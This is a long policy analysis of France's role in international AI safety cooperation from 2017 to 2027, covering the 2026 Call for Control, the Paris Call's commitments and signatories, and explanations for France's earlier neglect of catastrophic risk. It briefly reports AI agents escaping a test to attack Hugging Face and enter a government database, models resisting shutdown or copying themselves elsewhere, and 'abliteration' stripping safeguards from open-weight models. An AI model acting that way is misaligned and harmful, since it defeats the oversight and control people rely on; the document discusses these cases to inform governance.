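The meeting was a briefing, so it could not create obligations. Kratsios's reply also made a binding resolution unlikely, since the United States could veto one. Barrot nevertheless described the meeting as the first stage of an international effort to regulate AI, which would take time but was "irreversible". The American position gives reason to doubt that prediction. But the meeting did get the heads of two leading developers to ask governments for common standards in front of the American and Chinese representatives.

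Macron's speech to the General Assembly on 22 September gives another reason for France's interest. He wanted every region to have its own computing power and models, and to be able to audit the systems it used rather than depend on "a handful of private actors". He also said France meant to take part in the race to build frontier AI. The accidents fitted France's older concern with sovereignty, because if American companies could not reliably control their models, France had one more reason to want to be able to examine them itself.

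### Why didn't France sign the Call for Control?

On 21 September, two days before the Council meeting, the office of Finland's president released a joint statement on keeping frontier AI under human control. The Dutch government published it the next day as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Leaders and ministers from 21 countries had joined it, as had European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. They included the heads of government of Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia and Singapore, but nobody from France.

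The signatories wanted three things, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*:

- Companies would have to test models before launch and give qualified outside experts enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments would coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region had access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
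- UN members would consider a new international body to set standards, check compliance and call governments together when AI passed agreed capability thresholds.

France gave no official reason at the time. Two days after the launch, Anne Le Hénanff, the minister for AI and digital affairs, had not commented, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. The article warned against reading a missing signature as opposition to the principle.

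Britain's behaviour supports that warning. It had not signed either, yet two days later Miliband argued for global safety standards. Barrot likewise asked the Council for a global mechanism, which is close to the signatories' third request. The United States, China, Japan and India had not signed either, so France may have preferred not to join one side just before chairing a meeting of signatories and non-signatories. It may also have wanted to save its signature for its own declaration.

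A third possibility is that the government still disliked mandatory testing, as it had in 2023. This is less convincing than it would have been in 2023, because the EU AI Act already requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk, so signing would have added little to the law in France. But it would have committed Macron personally to defending a duty that his government had once tried to replace with codes of conduct. No public evidence settles which of these explanations is right.

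### What does the Paris Call promise?

Macron brought together about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers on 9 November, in Paris and by video. They said they were building on efforts including the Call for Control, the Security Council meeting, the companies' promises in Seoul and the G7 meeting at Evian. They did not mention the summit France hosted in February 2025.

The declaration has three parts, on evaluation, responsibility and the sharing of information. Its wording varies a great deal in strength. In some places the signatories "commit" to do something, while in others they only "recognize" that it would be useful. The Government of the Netherlands' version makes it possible to separate the two:

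| Subject | What the signatories promised | What they only recognised or left open |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A common framework; publication of non-sensitive findings in a standard format; a public repository | What the repository will contain; how much risk is too much |
| Outside testing | Compliance with national safety standards, with independent evaluation | How far each developer must cooperate, which depends on what is "appropriate" |
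| Shutdown | Mechanisms to stop models within the developer's control, including in training and internal use | Real-time monitoring for new capabilities |
| Liability | Nothing specific | The need for laws to make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage |
| Open-weight models | Nothing specific | The risk that people remove safeguards |
| Incidents | To share information and build early warning systems | A common classification; whether a new cooperation mechanism would help |
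| Whistleblowers | Secure and confidential channels, which governments will provide | Reporting lines inside companies that protect researchers |

Publishing findings in a standard format, as the signatories promised, would make different institutes' results easier to compare. The exception for sensitive findings is reasonable but broad. If evaluators discovered that a model could guide a beginner through making a nerve agent, publishing the details would help people who want to make one. There is much less reason to withhold a finding that a model resists shutdown, but the signatories did not settle who decides what is sensitive.

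**Responsibility.** The signatories promised "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. How much this requires depends on the country. In France, the EU AI Act imposes legal duties, but where authorities have not set or recognised any standards, the promise requires nothing. Developers also promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They agreed to support independent evaluators only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with their existing practices. A company that already refuses to let outsiders test its models before release could therefore argue that it was keeping its promise.

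The signatories left liability to future laws. If an AI agent escaped from a test in California and shut down a hospital in Lyon, the declaration would not determine whom the hospital could sue, or in which country. The governments only recognised that laws should make this clear, and gave legal certainty for companies as one reason.

The **shutdown** promise bears most directly on the summer's accidents because it covers models in training and internal use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a test, not in a product on sale, so a rule that applied only from release would not have covered them.

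But a shutdown mechanism helps only if somebody notices the problem in time, and by Barrot's account the July accident lasted from the 9th to the 13th. Raja Chatila raised this objection to OPECST's "red buttons" in 2017. Nine years later, companies have promised shutdown mechanisms but have only recognised the importance of monitoring. Their promise also applies only to operations within the developer's control, so it would not cover a model that had copied itself to somebody else's servers.

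The same limit excludes open-weight models that people have downloaded. The companies acknowledged the risk that people will remove a model's safeguards, for example through "abliteration", which alters the model's internal workings so that it stops refusing requests. They also said it was important to address this risk while keeping the benefits of open-weight development for research, innovation and safety. They did not agree to test whether a model's safeguards survive such changes before publishing its weights, or to withhold a model that fails. That suits Mistral and Hugging Face, which both signed and depend on open models. The agreement changes almost nothing for someone who asks a downloaded model about nerve agents.

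France had gone to the Security Council because of AI accidents, and Bengio, Altman and Amodei had all asked there for a shared way to report them. The Paris signatories committed in general terms to reporting and early warning, but they only recognised the value of classifying incidents in the same way, sharing "timely information" about them, and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They set no deadline for reports, so if another AI agent entered a government database, three months could again pass before the public heard about it, without anyone clearly breaking the declaration.

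Governments, rather than companies, promised to let employees and others with reasonable grounds for concern about systemic risks report them without fear of legal or professional retaliation. France has had a general law protecting whistleblowers since 2016, so keeping the promise should take little extra effort. It could still matter a great deal for the risk of losing control of AI, because a company's own staff are often the only people who see how a model behaves before release.

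### Who signed?

The first lists had six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The Dutch government's list adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits Sakana AI, a Japanese developer.

The lists differ partly because the list of signatories was never meant to be final. Anadolu Agency, citing the Canadian prime minister's office, reported that the declaration remained open and that its organisers would keep updating the signatories. This can explain the extra countries but not the missing company. Later reports also don't always have longer lists. The Dutch government posted its page on the morning of 10 November, but Stanciuc still counted six countries that evening, probably from an earlier official list.

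Four of the five governments that first joined France in the declaration had already signed the Call for Control, so without the three additions Macron would have gained very little new support among states. Two of the additions, Britain and Japan, had not signed the Call for Control, and one of them had also refused to sign the 2025 summit statement.

The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign. The declaration therefore covers two of the most important American developers but not the government that regulates them. Macron wrote that day that he had obtained commitments "from everyone" on the three priorities, which overstated the American commitment. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

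In Paris, OpenAI and Anthropic themselves signed promises about shutdown and disclosure, something the Call for Control did not achieve. The Call's signatories made stronger demands, including mandatory testing, but they were governments telling companies what to do. The Paris text does not require every model to be tested before release, and it includes no plan for an international body to check compliance.

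### Does the declaration lack teeth?

CeSIA, the French group behind the campaign for red lines, said that it did, and the wording supports this criticism. There are no shared limits on risk, so a company could evaluate a model, find it dangerous, disclose this and release it anyway, unless a national law prohibited it. There is also no penalty for breaking a promise and no body to decide whether someone has.

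Barrot wrote that the summer's accidents had happened even though OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised to make their models more secure. His point also supports CeSIA's view, though he did not intend it to. If earlier promises did not prevent the accidents, a government needs some reason to expect new ones to work better.

Other safety organisations signed the declaration, including SaferAI and Bengio's organisation, LawZero, according to Anadolu. They may have reasoned that campaigners and journalists can hold a company to a public promise, and that governments can later write it into law. The shutdown promise would be well suited to legislation, because an inspector could ask a developer to demonstrate the mechanism during a training run. The promise to support outside evaluation "where appropriate" would be much harder to enforce.

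The Seoul commitments at least had a deadline, so outsiders could see who was late, but the Paris signatories set no date for the common framework, the public repository or the whistleblower channels.

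## Why did catastrophic risk stay marginal in French policy for so long?

OPECST recommended "red buttons" for AI systems nine years before the Paris Call put loss of control into a French-led declaration, so French politicians had heard about the danger long before they made it a priority. People who follow French policy have proposed or implied five explanations for the delay: the habits of rights law, the interests of national AI companies, scepticism among French scientists and thinkers, distrust of an agenda led by Britain and the United States, and the late arrival of a French safety community. Each implies something different about how France would have behaved, so they can be tested against the record.

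### Was France unusual?

Before 2023, France was much like other countries in this respect. *Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2021) compared the AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany through a close reading of 14 official documents, looking at how governments combined recurring themes into a story. All four governments told much the same story, in which AI is coming whatever anyone does, countries that fall behind will suffer, and the outcome is uncertain enough for good leadership to matter. They differed on the purpose of AI, which was mainly social order in the Chinese documents, free-market growth in the American ones, manufacturing with an ethical commitment in the German ones, and human flourishing in the French ones.

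In March 2018, Macron warned of an "Orwellian syndrome", in which technology would become a means of control instead of an instrument of freedom. This was the same fear that SAFARI had raised, that people with power would use machines to control everyone else. He was not warning that the machines would escape control.

All three French documents in the study date from that month, so the study can't explain what France did in 2023 or 2026. But one observation by Bareis and Katzenbach does fit 2026: leaders who emphasise the dangers of a technology can present themselves as the people who will prevent the worst. A government can therefore start talking about catastrophe without giving up its ambition to lead.

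Other studies also found that governments put the economy first. According to *Strategic AI Governance* (2024), Radu analysed 12 national strategies from 2016 to 2019, including those of France, Britain and Germany, and found that governments preferred to combine political will and public money with the interests of industry. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) sorted the goals in national strategies into twelve types. Competitiveness and scientific leadership were central, while only 45% of the strategies included national security. Such counts don't measure how much governments cared about each goal. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on AI sovereignty, likewise treats strategies as evidence of what institutions intend rather than what they later do.

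Villani's half-sentence on existential threats was therefore fairly ordinary for 2018. France's continued resistance to the subject from 2023 to 2025 is harder to explain, because Britain had by then made such threats a matter for heads of government.

### The habits of rights law

Crépel and Cardon come closest to proposing this explanation. Their contrast between "critique" and "prophecy" suggests that a state used to protecting individuals would not know how to respond to a warning about a threat to everybody, though they did not study French policy.

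If so, we would expect French governments to have neglected catastrophic risk while defending rules that protect individuals. They did neglect catastrophic risk, but they did not defend those rules. In 2023, the French government opposed the duties that the European Parliament wanted for large models, even though these covered fundamental rights as well as safety. Two years later, it asked the EU to delay the rules on uses such as recruitment and benefits, which are cases that rights law handles well.

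The Paris summit also fits poorly with the explanation that rights law guided French policy. CSIS noted that when Macron described a European model for AI there, he emphasized intellectual property, creativity and the protection of children. He left out fundamental rights, safety and trustworthiness, which had been central to the EU's approach since 2020. A government guided by rights law would be unlikely to play down rights other than child protection at its own summit.

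Rights law does explain a gap in the institutions. It gave the CNIL a large job that did not include looking for catastrophic risks, and for decades nobody else was responsible for looking for them either.

### The interests of AI companies

GZERO Media's *France puts the AI in laissez faire* traces the government's business-friendly turn to late 2023, when France tried to weaken the AI Act to help companies such as Mistral. If this explanation is right, France will resist duties that are expensive for its companies and accept the rest.

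This explanation fits France's turn against duties for general-purpose AI in 2023, the year Mistral was founded. It also fits the Paris summit, where Mensch and Google's head, Sundar Pichai, both used their speeches to argue for acceleration, according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). But OPECST and Villani had set extreme risks aside five or six years before Mistral existed. The explanation covers those years only if it is about the wish to create a French industry, a wish much older than any one company.

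Mistral's signature on the Paris Call looks like a problem because the company doesn't sign everything. After the Paris summit, the Bertelsmann Foundation observed that a voluntary scheme had more than 130 signatories, while Mistral was holding back and urging regulatory caution.

The wording of the Paris Call helps explain the difference. The first point of consensus in the Government of the Netherlands' text is the need for a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework", which is what companies usually ask for. EU law already required more of Mistral's largest models than the Paris Call did. Signing therefore added little to the company's obligations, and refusing an invitation from its own country's president would have been embarrassing.

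This account is reasonable, but it is hard to refute because it can explain both refusals and signatures. A better test would be a rule that would really hurt Mistral, such as a ban on publishing the weights of a dangerous model if people could easily remove its safeguards. If the French government supported that rule over Mistral's objections, company interests would look much less important.

### Sceptical scientists and thinkers

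Critics of the government's AI Commission implied this explanation when they complained that the Commission had barely examined the warnings it rejected. If the explanation is right, official reports will repeat the sceptics' arguments, and policy will change when the sceptics change their minds or lose influence.

The reports do repeat those arguments, and LeCun, Mensch and Julia all sat on the Commission. But LeCun was still attacking fears of extinction in May 2026, so the policy changed without him changing his mind.

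Policy may also have shaped the advice the government received, because governments choose their advisers, and one that wants to lead in AI will tend to recruit optimists.

French experts were never unanimous about catastrophic risk. Pouget wrote in July 2024 that public and expert opinion both favoured caution. Research on other countries suggests that such disagreement is normal. In *Negotiating AI(s) futures*, which did not cover France, Richter, Katzenbach and Zeng interviewed people from industry, government, universities, the media and civil society in the United States, China and Germany, and found competing views of AI within each country. Hoang and El Mhamdi's 2019 book shows that the French government could have found worried researchers at home, but the sceptics it chose to listen to had more influence on policy.

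### Distrust of London and Washington

Pouget, then at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, made the fullest case for this explanation. He thought France's vision was "at least in part designed to oppose" the American and British habit of treating frontier AI as a security problem. He linked this to de Gaulle's legacy and to Macron's wish for a European "third way" between the United States and China. Openness was central to the French alternative because shared software and open models help newcomers compete with the American giants. France also looked for other partners, and it published a joint declaration with China on governing AI in May 2024, shortly before the Seoul summit.

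If this view is right, France would be more resistant to warnings about catastrophe when Britain or the United States leads than when someone else does. The Paris summit fits this pattern, but the 2023 dispute does not, because the strict duties France resisted came from the European Parliament.

The Call for Control is an even better test. Norwegian and Finnish leaders headed the list of signatories, and neither Britain nor the United States was on it. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) also calls for stronger oversight that doesn't widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. France had made much the same point about access at its own summit, but it was not among the launch signatories.

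French leaders' desire to lead is a simpler motive and fits better. It would account for the Paris summit, the Security Council meeting, the Paris Call and the missing signature. But it doesn't explain why they chose to lead on investment in 2025 and on accidents in 2026.

### A late safety community

One possible explanation is that France had few specialists in AI safety. CeSIA suggested this indirectly when it described its courses as the first accredited ones on the subject in France. If this is right, ministers would rarely have heard the case for preparing for a catastrophe, and their interest should have grown as specialists became more numerous.

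This explanation fits the early years well, when OPECST's members heard the case for concern from researchers at Oxford, but it fits February 2025 less well. By then CeSIA, SaferAI and Pause IA existed and the *International AI Safety Report* had just come out, yet the leaders' statement still did not mention catastrophic risk.

The timing of the change in 2026 suggests that the accidents caused it. In June, G7 leaders met the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral at Evian. ARY News' *Europe frets about U.S. AI as tech world flocks to France* listed the subjects as competitiveness, regulation and dependence on Chinese minerals. France raised loss of control at the Security Council only after the attack on Hugging Face in July. French campaigners may have helped officials understand what had happened, but they had been giving similar warnings for two years with much less success.

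### The explanations against the record

| Explanation | 2017–2018: reports set extreme risks aside | 2023: France opposes EU duties | 2025: summit statement omits catastrophe | September 2026: France absent from the Call for Control | November 2026: Paris Call names loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights law | Fits | Does not fit; the duties also protected rights | Weak; Macron played down rights too | No clear prediction | Does not fit |
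| Company interests | Fits only as a wish to create an industry | Fits | Fits | Fits, since the Call demanded mandatory testing | Fits if the promises cost Mistral little |
| Sceptical thinkers | Fits | Partly; the dispute was also about who should bear the duties | Fits | Partly | Does not fit; leading sceptics had not changed their minds |
| Distrust of Britain and the United States | Weak; neither government was yet leading such an agenda | Does not fit; the European Parliament led | Fits | Does not fit; Norway and Finland led | Fits, since France led |
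| Late safety community | Fits | Fits | Weak; the groups already existed | Weak | Partly; the accidents came first |

### What Britain and Germany add

The British government wanted AI investment too, and in March 2023 it promised "pro-innovation" regulation without a new law. But in its 2021 AI strategy, it had already said that it took the long-term risk of non-aligned general AI seriously. In June 2023, it put Ian Hogarth, an investor who had warned of a race to "God-like AI", in charge of a £100 million task force on advanced models. Britain also had Google DeepMind in London and research centres on catastrophic risk that had opened at Oxford in 2005 and Cambridge in 2012. Wanting investment evidently doesn't stop a government from worrying about catastrophe, and it probably helps to have people nearby who have studied the subject for years. The British case is the best evidence for the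 safety-community explanation.

Britain and France differed less than they appeared to at the Bletchley summit. Britain had left the EU and had no vote on the AI Act, so it could talk about catastrophic risk without deciding whether to impose duties on developers. France signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, the same month that it opposed those duties. Neither government was then trying to make safety testing compulsory.

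Germany is a closer match for France. It has a strong data-protection tradition, dating from a 1970 law in the state of Hesse, and it joined France in opposing the duties for large models. Yet Chancellor Friedrich Merz signed the Call for Control. This is further evidence against the rights-law explanation, since Germany's data-protection tradition did not stop it from taking up frontier risks.

It also gives some support to the explanation based on company interests. Aleph Alpha, the German developer that had objected to the duties, stopped trying to compete with the largest models in 2024, so Germany had less to protect by 2026, while France still had Mistral. But Merz led a different government from the one that had opposed the duties, and the Call was not binding. Germany signed this more demanding text but is not on the Government of the Netherlands' list of signatories to the Paris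 Call, which suggests that a signature can depend on diplomacy as much as on a country's view of the risk.

### Which explanations survive?

The documents show what the three governments proposed in 2023, who sat on the AI Commission, which declarations Macron joined, and that the Commission said it suspected American motives. They do not show that Mistral's lobbying changed the government's mind, or why France stayed out of the Call for Control. Analysts infer the French government's motives from timing and from who benefited. The internal papers of the General Secretariat for European Affairs, the office that settles French negotiating positions in Brussels, would be much better evidence than ministers' speeches.

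On the public record, the biggest reason catastrophic risk stayed marginal was France's wish to build its own AI industry. That wish predated Mistral, which then gave the government a concrete reason to oppose binding duties. Sceptical advisers made catastrophic risk easier to ignore, and few specialists were there to contradict them. Rights law contributed by giving the main regulator a different task. France's wish to lead mostly affected where it raised the subject and whose declaration it signed.

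None of these explanations would have predicted the change in 2026 without that summer's accidents. But the government did not have to choose between safety and its industrial ambitions, because the companies involved in the accidents were American. A serious accident caused by a Mistral model would be a harder test of its new position.

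## Has France helped or hindered international cooperation on AI safety?

France put AI on the international agenda early but did little for cooperation on AI safety until 2026. In 2018 France and Canada proposed an expert panel that became the Global Partnership on AI, and in 2025 France hosted a summit that left out catastrophic risk. In 2026 it chaired the G7 and, for a month, the UN Security Council, and used both positions to bring governments together with the heads of AI companies. Neither the United States nor China signed either of the two declarations on frontier models made that autumn.

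### A climate panel for AI

Macron proposed an international panel on AI in March 2018, when he presented the national strategy. According to United Nations University's *Why We Need an Intergovernmental Panel for Artificial Intelligence*, it was modelled on the IPCC, the UN's panel on climate change. The IPCC reviews existing research rather than doing its own. Governments then approve the summary line by line, which makes it hard for them to dispute the science later in negotiations. A similar panel could have given governments an agreed account of what AI systems could do and how they might fail.

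The Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) called only for a "study group" that would help others share research results and good practice. The group's mandate, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, allowed it to write reports at its members' request. The suggested subjects included privacy, trust, the future of work and human rights, but not accidents or loss of control. Villani had set the same priorities for France a few months earlier.

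The two governments then looked for partners. The Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community* (2019) quotes Cédric O, then France's digital minister, on the effort to bring in other G7 countries. Global Government Forum's *French and Canadians to launch global panel on ethical AI* reports plans to launch the panel at the G7 summit in Biarritz that August, with a steering committee, a secretariat and working groups. *Nature*'s *International AI ethics panel must be independent* (2019) supports the panel but calls for it to be shielded from undue influence.

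The panel's launch slipped by almost a year, partly because the American government feared that the panel would lead to heavy regulation. In May 2020, Michael Kratsios, then the American chief technology officer, announced that the United States would join after all, to help democracies counter China. Six years later, he told the Security Council that the United States would not accept global governance of AI.

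The Global Partnership on AI began work in June 2020. Science|Business' *global artificial intelligence research council launches* lists 15 founding members, including the United States, India and the EU but not China. Yoshua Bengio agreed to co-chair the partnership's group on responsible AI, and other groups dealt with data, work and innovation. Its experts published advice on using AI against climate change in 2021. In 2023, one of its projects argued that developers should not release a text generator without a reliable tool for detecting its output. Safety researchers also want conditions on the release of dangerous models, but this one was meant to limit fake text.

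The partnership stayed weak because no government had to use its work. The IPCC writes its assessments for countries negotiating climate treaties, but nobody was negotiating a treaty on AI. Canada and France each paid for a centre to support the experts, which was enough for individual projects but not for regular assessments of the whole field. The partnership also overlapped with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which had adopted its own AI principles in 2019. After the Bletchley summit, governments wanted a scientific report on frontier AI and asked Bengio, rather than the partnership, to lead it.

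In July 2024, the members agreed to merge the partnership with the OECD's work on AI, which brought 44 countries together and gave the experts a larger permanent staff. The OECD has since collected companies' reports on how they follow the code of conduct from the Hiroshima process, which the G7 began under Japan's presidency in 2023. The reports are useful for comparing companies, but reporting is voluntary and the OECD does not test the models.

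France was right to propose an IPCC for AI, and did so years before most governments saw a need for one. But it gave the body it founded, the Global Partnership on AI, little scope to address the gravest risks. Bengio's safety report and the UN's scientific panel on AI, which he co-chairs, have both come closer to the IPCC model than the partnership ever did.

### Did the summits after Paris return to safety?

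India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. The organisers focused on development, skills and access to computing power. Macron attended, defended European regulation and promised to make protecting children a priority of France's G7 presidency.

More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, supported the final declaration in New Delhi. The Trump administration was willing to sign a broad joint statement on AI, so its objection in Paris the year before was to something more specific. But the declaration was general and voluntary, and it did not commit countries to common rules. Kratsios, who led the American delegation, rejected global governance in New Delhi too.

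The companies' promises changed even more than the governments'. In Seoul, companies had promised to set thresholds beyond which they would not develop or deploy a model. In New Delhi, leading developers promised to publish statistics on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages, neither of which limits how dangerous a model can be. The testing promise still has some value for safety, since the network of AI safety institutes had found that safeguards tended to be weaker outside English.

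Work on frontier risks continued meanwhile, mostly among specialists at the EU's AI Office and the safety institutes. After the accidents of July 2026, presidents and prime ministers took up the subject again, but at the UN and in separate declarations rather than at the summits. Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. It signed the Bletchley and Paris statements but neither of the 2026 declarations, so it has not yet shown whether it will bring frontier risks back to the summits.

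### Company heads at the G7 table

France hosted the G7 summit at Evian from 15 to 17 June 2026 and ended it with a working lunch on AI. *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) described the lunch as only the second time that G7 leaders had met company representatives in a formal summit session. The first was also in France, when Nicolas Sarkozy invited internet executives to Deauville in 2011.

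Eleven chief executives took part, according to POLITICO's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026), including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Mistral and the British company Synthesia. Five days earlier, the American government had restricted foreign access to Anthropic's best models. Macron sat beside Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and President Trump sat between Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to Axios' *New global order* (2026). The order against Anthropic had just shown that AI companies have less power than Axios claimed when it concluded that they were now the equivalent of nation-states.

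Newsday (2026) reported that Macron urged democracies to regulate advanced AI together. Altman asked for an "international forum" where countries could draw up safeguards, and said that safety should not be left to technology companies. These appeals did not commit anyone to tests or limits.

The participants also wanted to beat China. Synthesia's head, Victor Riparbelli, told POLITICO that the G7 and its allies had to win the AI race and keep autocratic countries from taking the lead. This aim is hard to reconcile with Macron's appeal, because governments that see AI as a race have a reason to avoid rules that slow their own companies, and China has little reason to report accidents to a group formed to defeat it. Three months later, France took the subject to the Security Council, where China has a seat and a veto.

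The clearest result of Evian came in November, when Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Synthesia signed the Paris Call. Google did not sign, although Hassabis had been at the lunch. Personal access to executives seems to have helped Macron obtain promises, but it was not enough to persuade every leading developer to sign.

### Who has signed what?

The table compares the two 2026 declarations with the Bletchley and Paris summit texts. For the Call for Control, it uses the launch list from Finland's president, which has 20 countries; the Dutch government's version from the next day has 21. For the Paris Call, it uses the Dutch government's list.

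| Country or group | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris summit, 2025 | Call for Control, 2026 | Paris Call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, Netherlands | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| France, Japan | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Finland, Norway | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Australia, Germany, Ireland, Kenya, Singapore, Spain, United Arab Emirates | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Denmark, Estonia, Kazakhstan, Latvia, South Africa | No | Yes | Yes | No |
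| Turkey | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Britain | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Bahrain | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Iceland, Moldova | No | No | Yes | No |
| Sierra Leone | No | No | No | Yes |
| Brazil, Chile, China, India, Indonesia, Italy, Nigeria, Rwanda, South Korea, Switzerland, Ukraine | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Israel, Philippines, Saudi Arabia, United States | Yes | No | No | No |
| Russia | No | No | No | No |
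| European Union | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the Commission's president | No |

Only Canada and the Netherlands signed all four as individual countries, though the EU's signature at Bletchley also covered Finland.

The absence of the United States and China matters most because most of the leading developers are there. Neither declaration binds Chinese laboratories, and the American companies that signed the Paris Call can leave at any time. India is missing from both 2026 lists, though it hosted the New Delhi summit and co-chaired the one in Paris. South Korea is also missing, though it hosted the summit where companies made their most demanding promises.

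Signing is also a poor measure of a government's effort. Italy signed neither declaration but must apply the EU AI Act, which requires more of developers than the Paris Call does. Both declarations may gain more signatures, since their organisers left them open.

### Did France split a coalition or widen one?

The case against France is that it left common thresholds for dangerous capabilities out of the leaders' statement when it hosted the meeting after Seoul, where governments had just promised to work on them. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the statement. France was also not among the 20 countries that asked for mandatory testing in September 2026.

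France did not drive the United States away from safety cooperation, since the Trump administration also stayed out of the Call for Control, which Norway and Finland led. France's breach with Britain was short, as Britain refused to sign the summit statement but signed the Paris Call 21 months later.

The Paris summit harmed the work of international cooperation more than its membership. Setting the thresholds promised in Seoul required ministers to meet, compare drafts and agree on numbers. No such meeting took place in Paris, though France could have held one with the governments that were willing.

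Defenders of the French approach can reply that its wider agenda brought in governments that later addressed the risks, and the signatures partly support this. Kazakhstan, Norway and South Africa had not been at Bletchley, but they signed the Paris statement in 2025 and then the Call for Control. Mexico, Morocco, Senegal and Thailand also signed in Paris but had not signed the Call when it launched.

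The Call for Control weakens this defence, however. It addressed dangerous models but also promised access to expertise and trusted evaluation, which attracted Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. Its organisers did not have to choose between safety and wide participation. But the Call came after the summer's accidents, and the same text might have found fewer supporters in February 2025.

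France's best contributions came from positions that Norway and Finland do not have. As president of the Security Council, France made the American, Chinese and Russian governments publicly state their views on loss of control. The answers were discouraging, but other governments now know where all three stand. Macron also persuaded companies to sign the Paris Call, while only governments signed the Call for Control.

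On balance, France slowed cooperation on AI safety in 2025 and helped it in 2026. Its help has produced no common rule so far, and the work on thresholds is still unfinished more than two years after the Seoul summit.

### What would Britain need from France in 2027?

Britain wants to broaden the autumn's declarations when it chairs the G20, a group of 19 large economies, the EU and the African Union. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham was presenting Britain as an honest broker. His proposed Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Leaders will meet on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*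 (2026).

Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, who used the G20 to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crash, according to the Greek news site Enikos's summary of a POLITICO analysis. It helped Brown that every member was already suffering from the crisis. Burnham is seeking agreement after accidents that did little damage to most G20 countries, and he also faces American reservations, Chinese ambitions and disagreements within his own government.

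According to the lists in the table, only eight of the 19 countries have signed at least one of the 2026 declarations: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Africa and Turkey. The other 11 are Argentina, Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Italy, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Korea and the United States. The G20 works by consensus, so any of them could block a joint text. Burnham could then settle for vague wording that everyone accepts or a stronger agreement among the countries willing to sign it.

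France cannot make the United States or China sign an agreement, but it could help. It co-chaired the Paris summit with India and published a joint declaration on AI with China in 2024, so its diplomats have already negotiated texts on AI with both countries. It could also press the Paris Call's signatories to finish a common system for classifying incidents before November 2027. Without one, an American company might report an AI agent's escape from a test as a serious accident, while a Chinese company might treat the same kind of event as an ordinary software fault.

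The third kind of help would be harder for France to give. Independent checks mean little if each developer decides when they are appropriate, as the Paris Call allows, so France would have to support compulsory checks, including on Mistral's most capable open-weight models before anyone can download them. The EU AI Act already gives France a legal basis for much of this. Britain has no equivalent law, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that Britain would seek an international agreement before passing one. If the G20 talks stall, Britain could end 2027 with neither a law nor an agreement.

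France would also have to support a text that carries another country's name, which it did not do with the Call for Control. Macron's willingness may not matter much, because he cannot stand in the presidential election in spring 2027 and his successor will represent France in Manchester. Two of the candidates, Marine Le Pen and Bruno Retailleau, want exemptions from the European rules on which France could base its support for compulsory checks.
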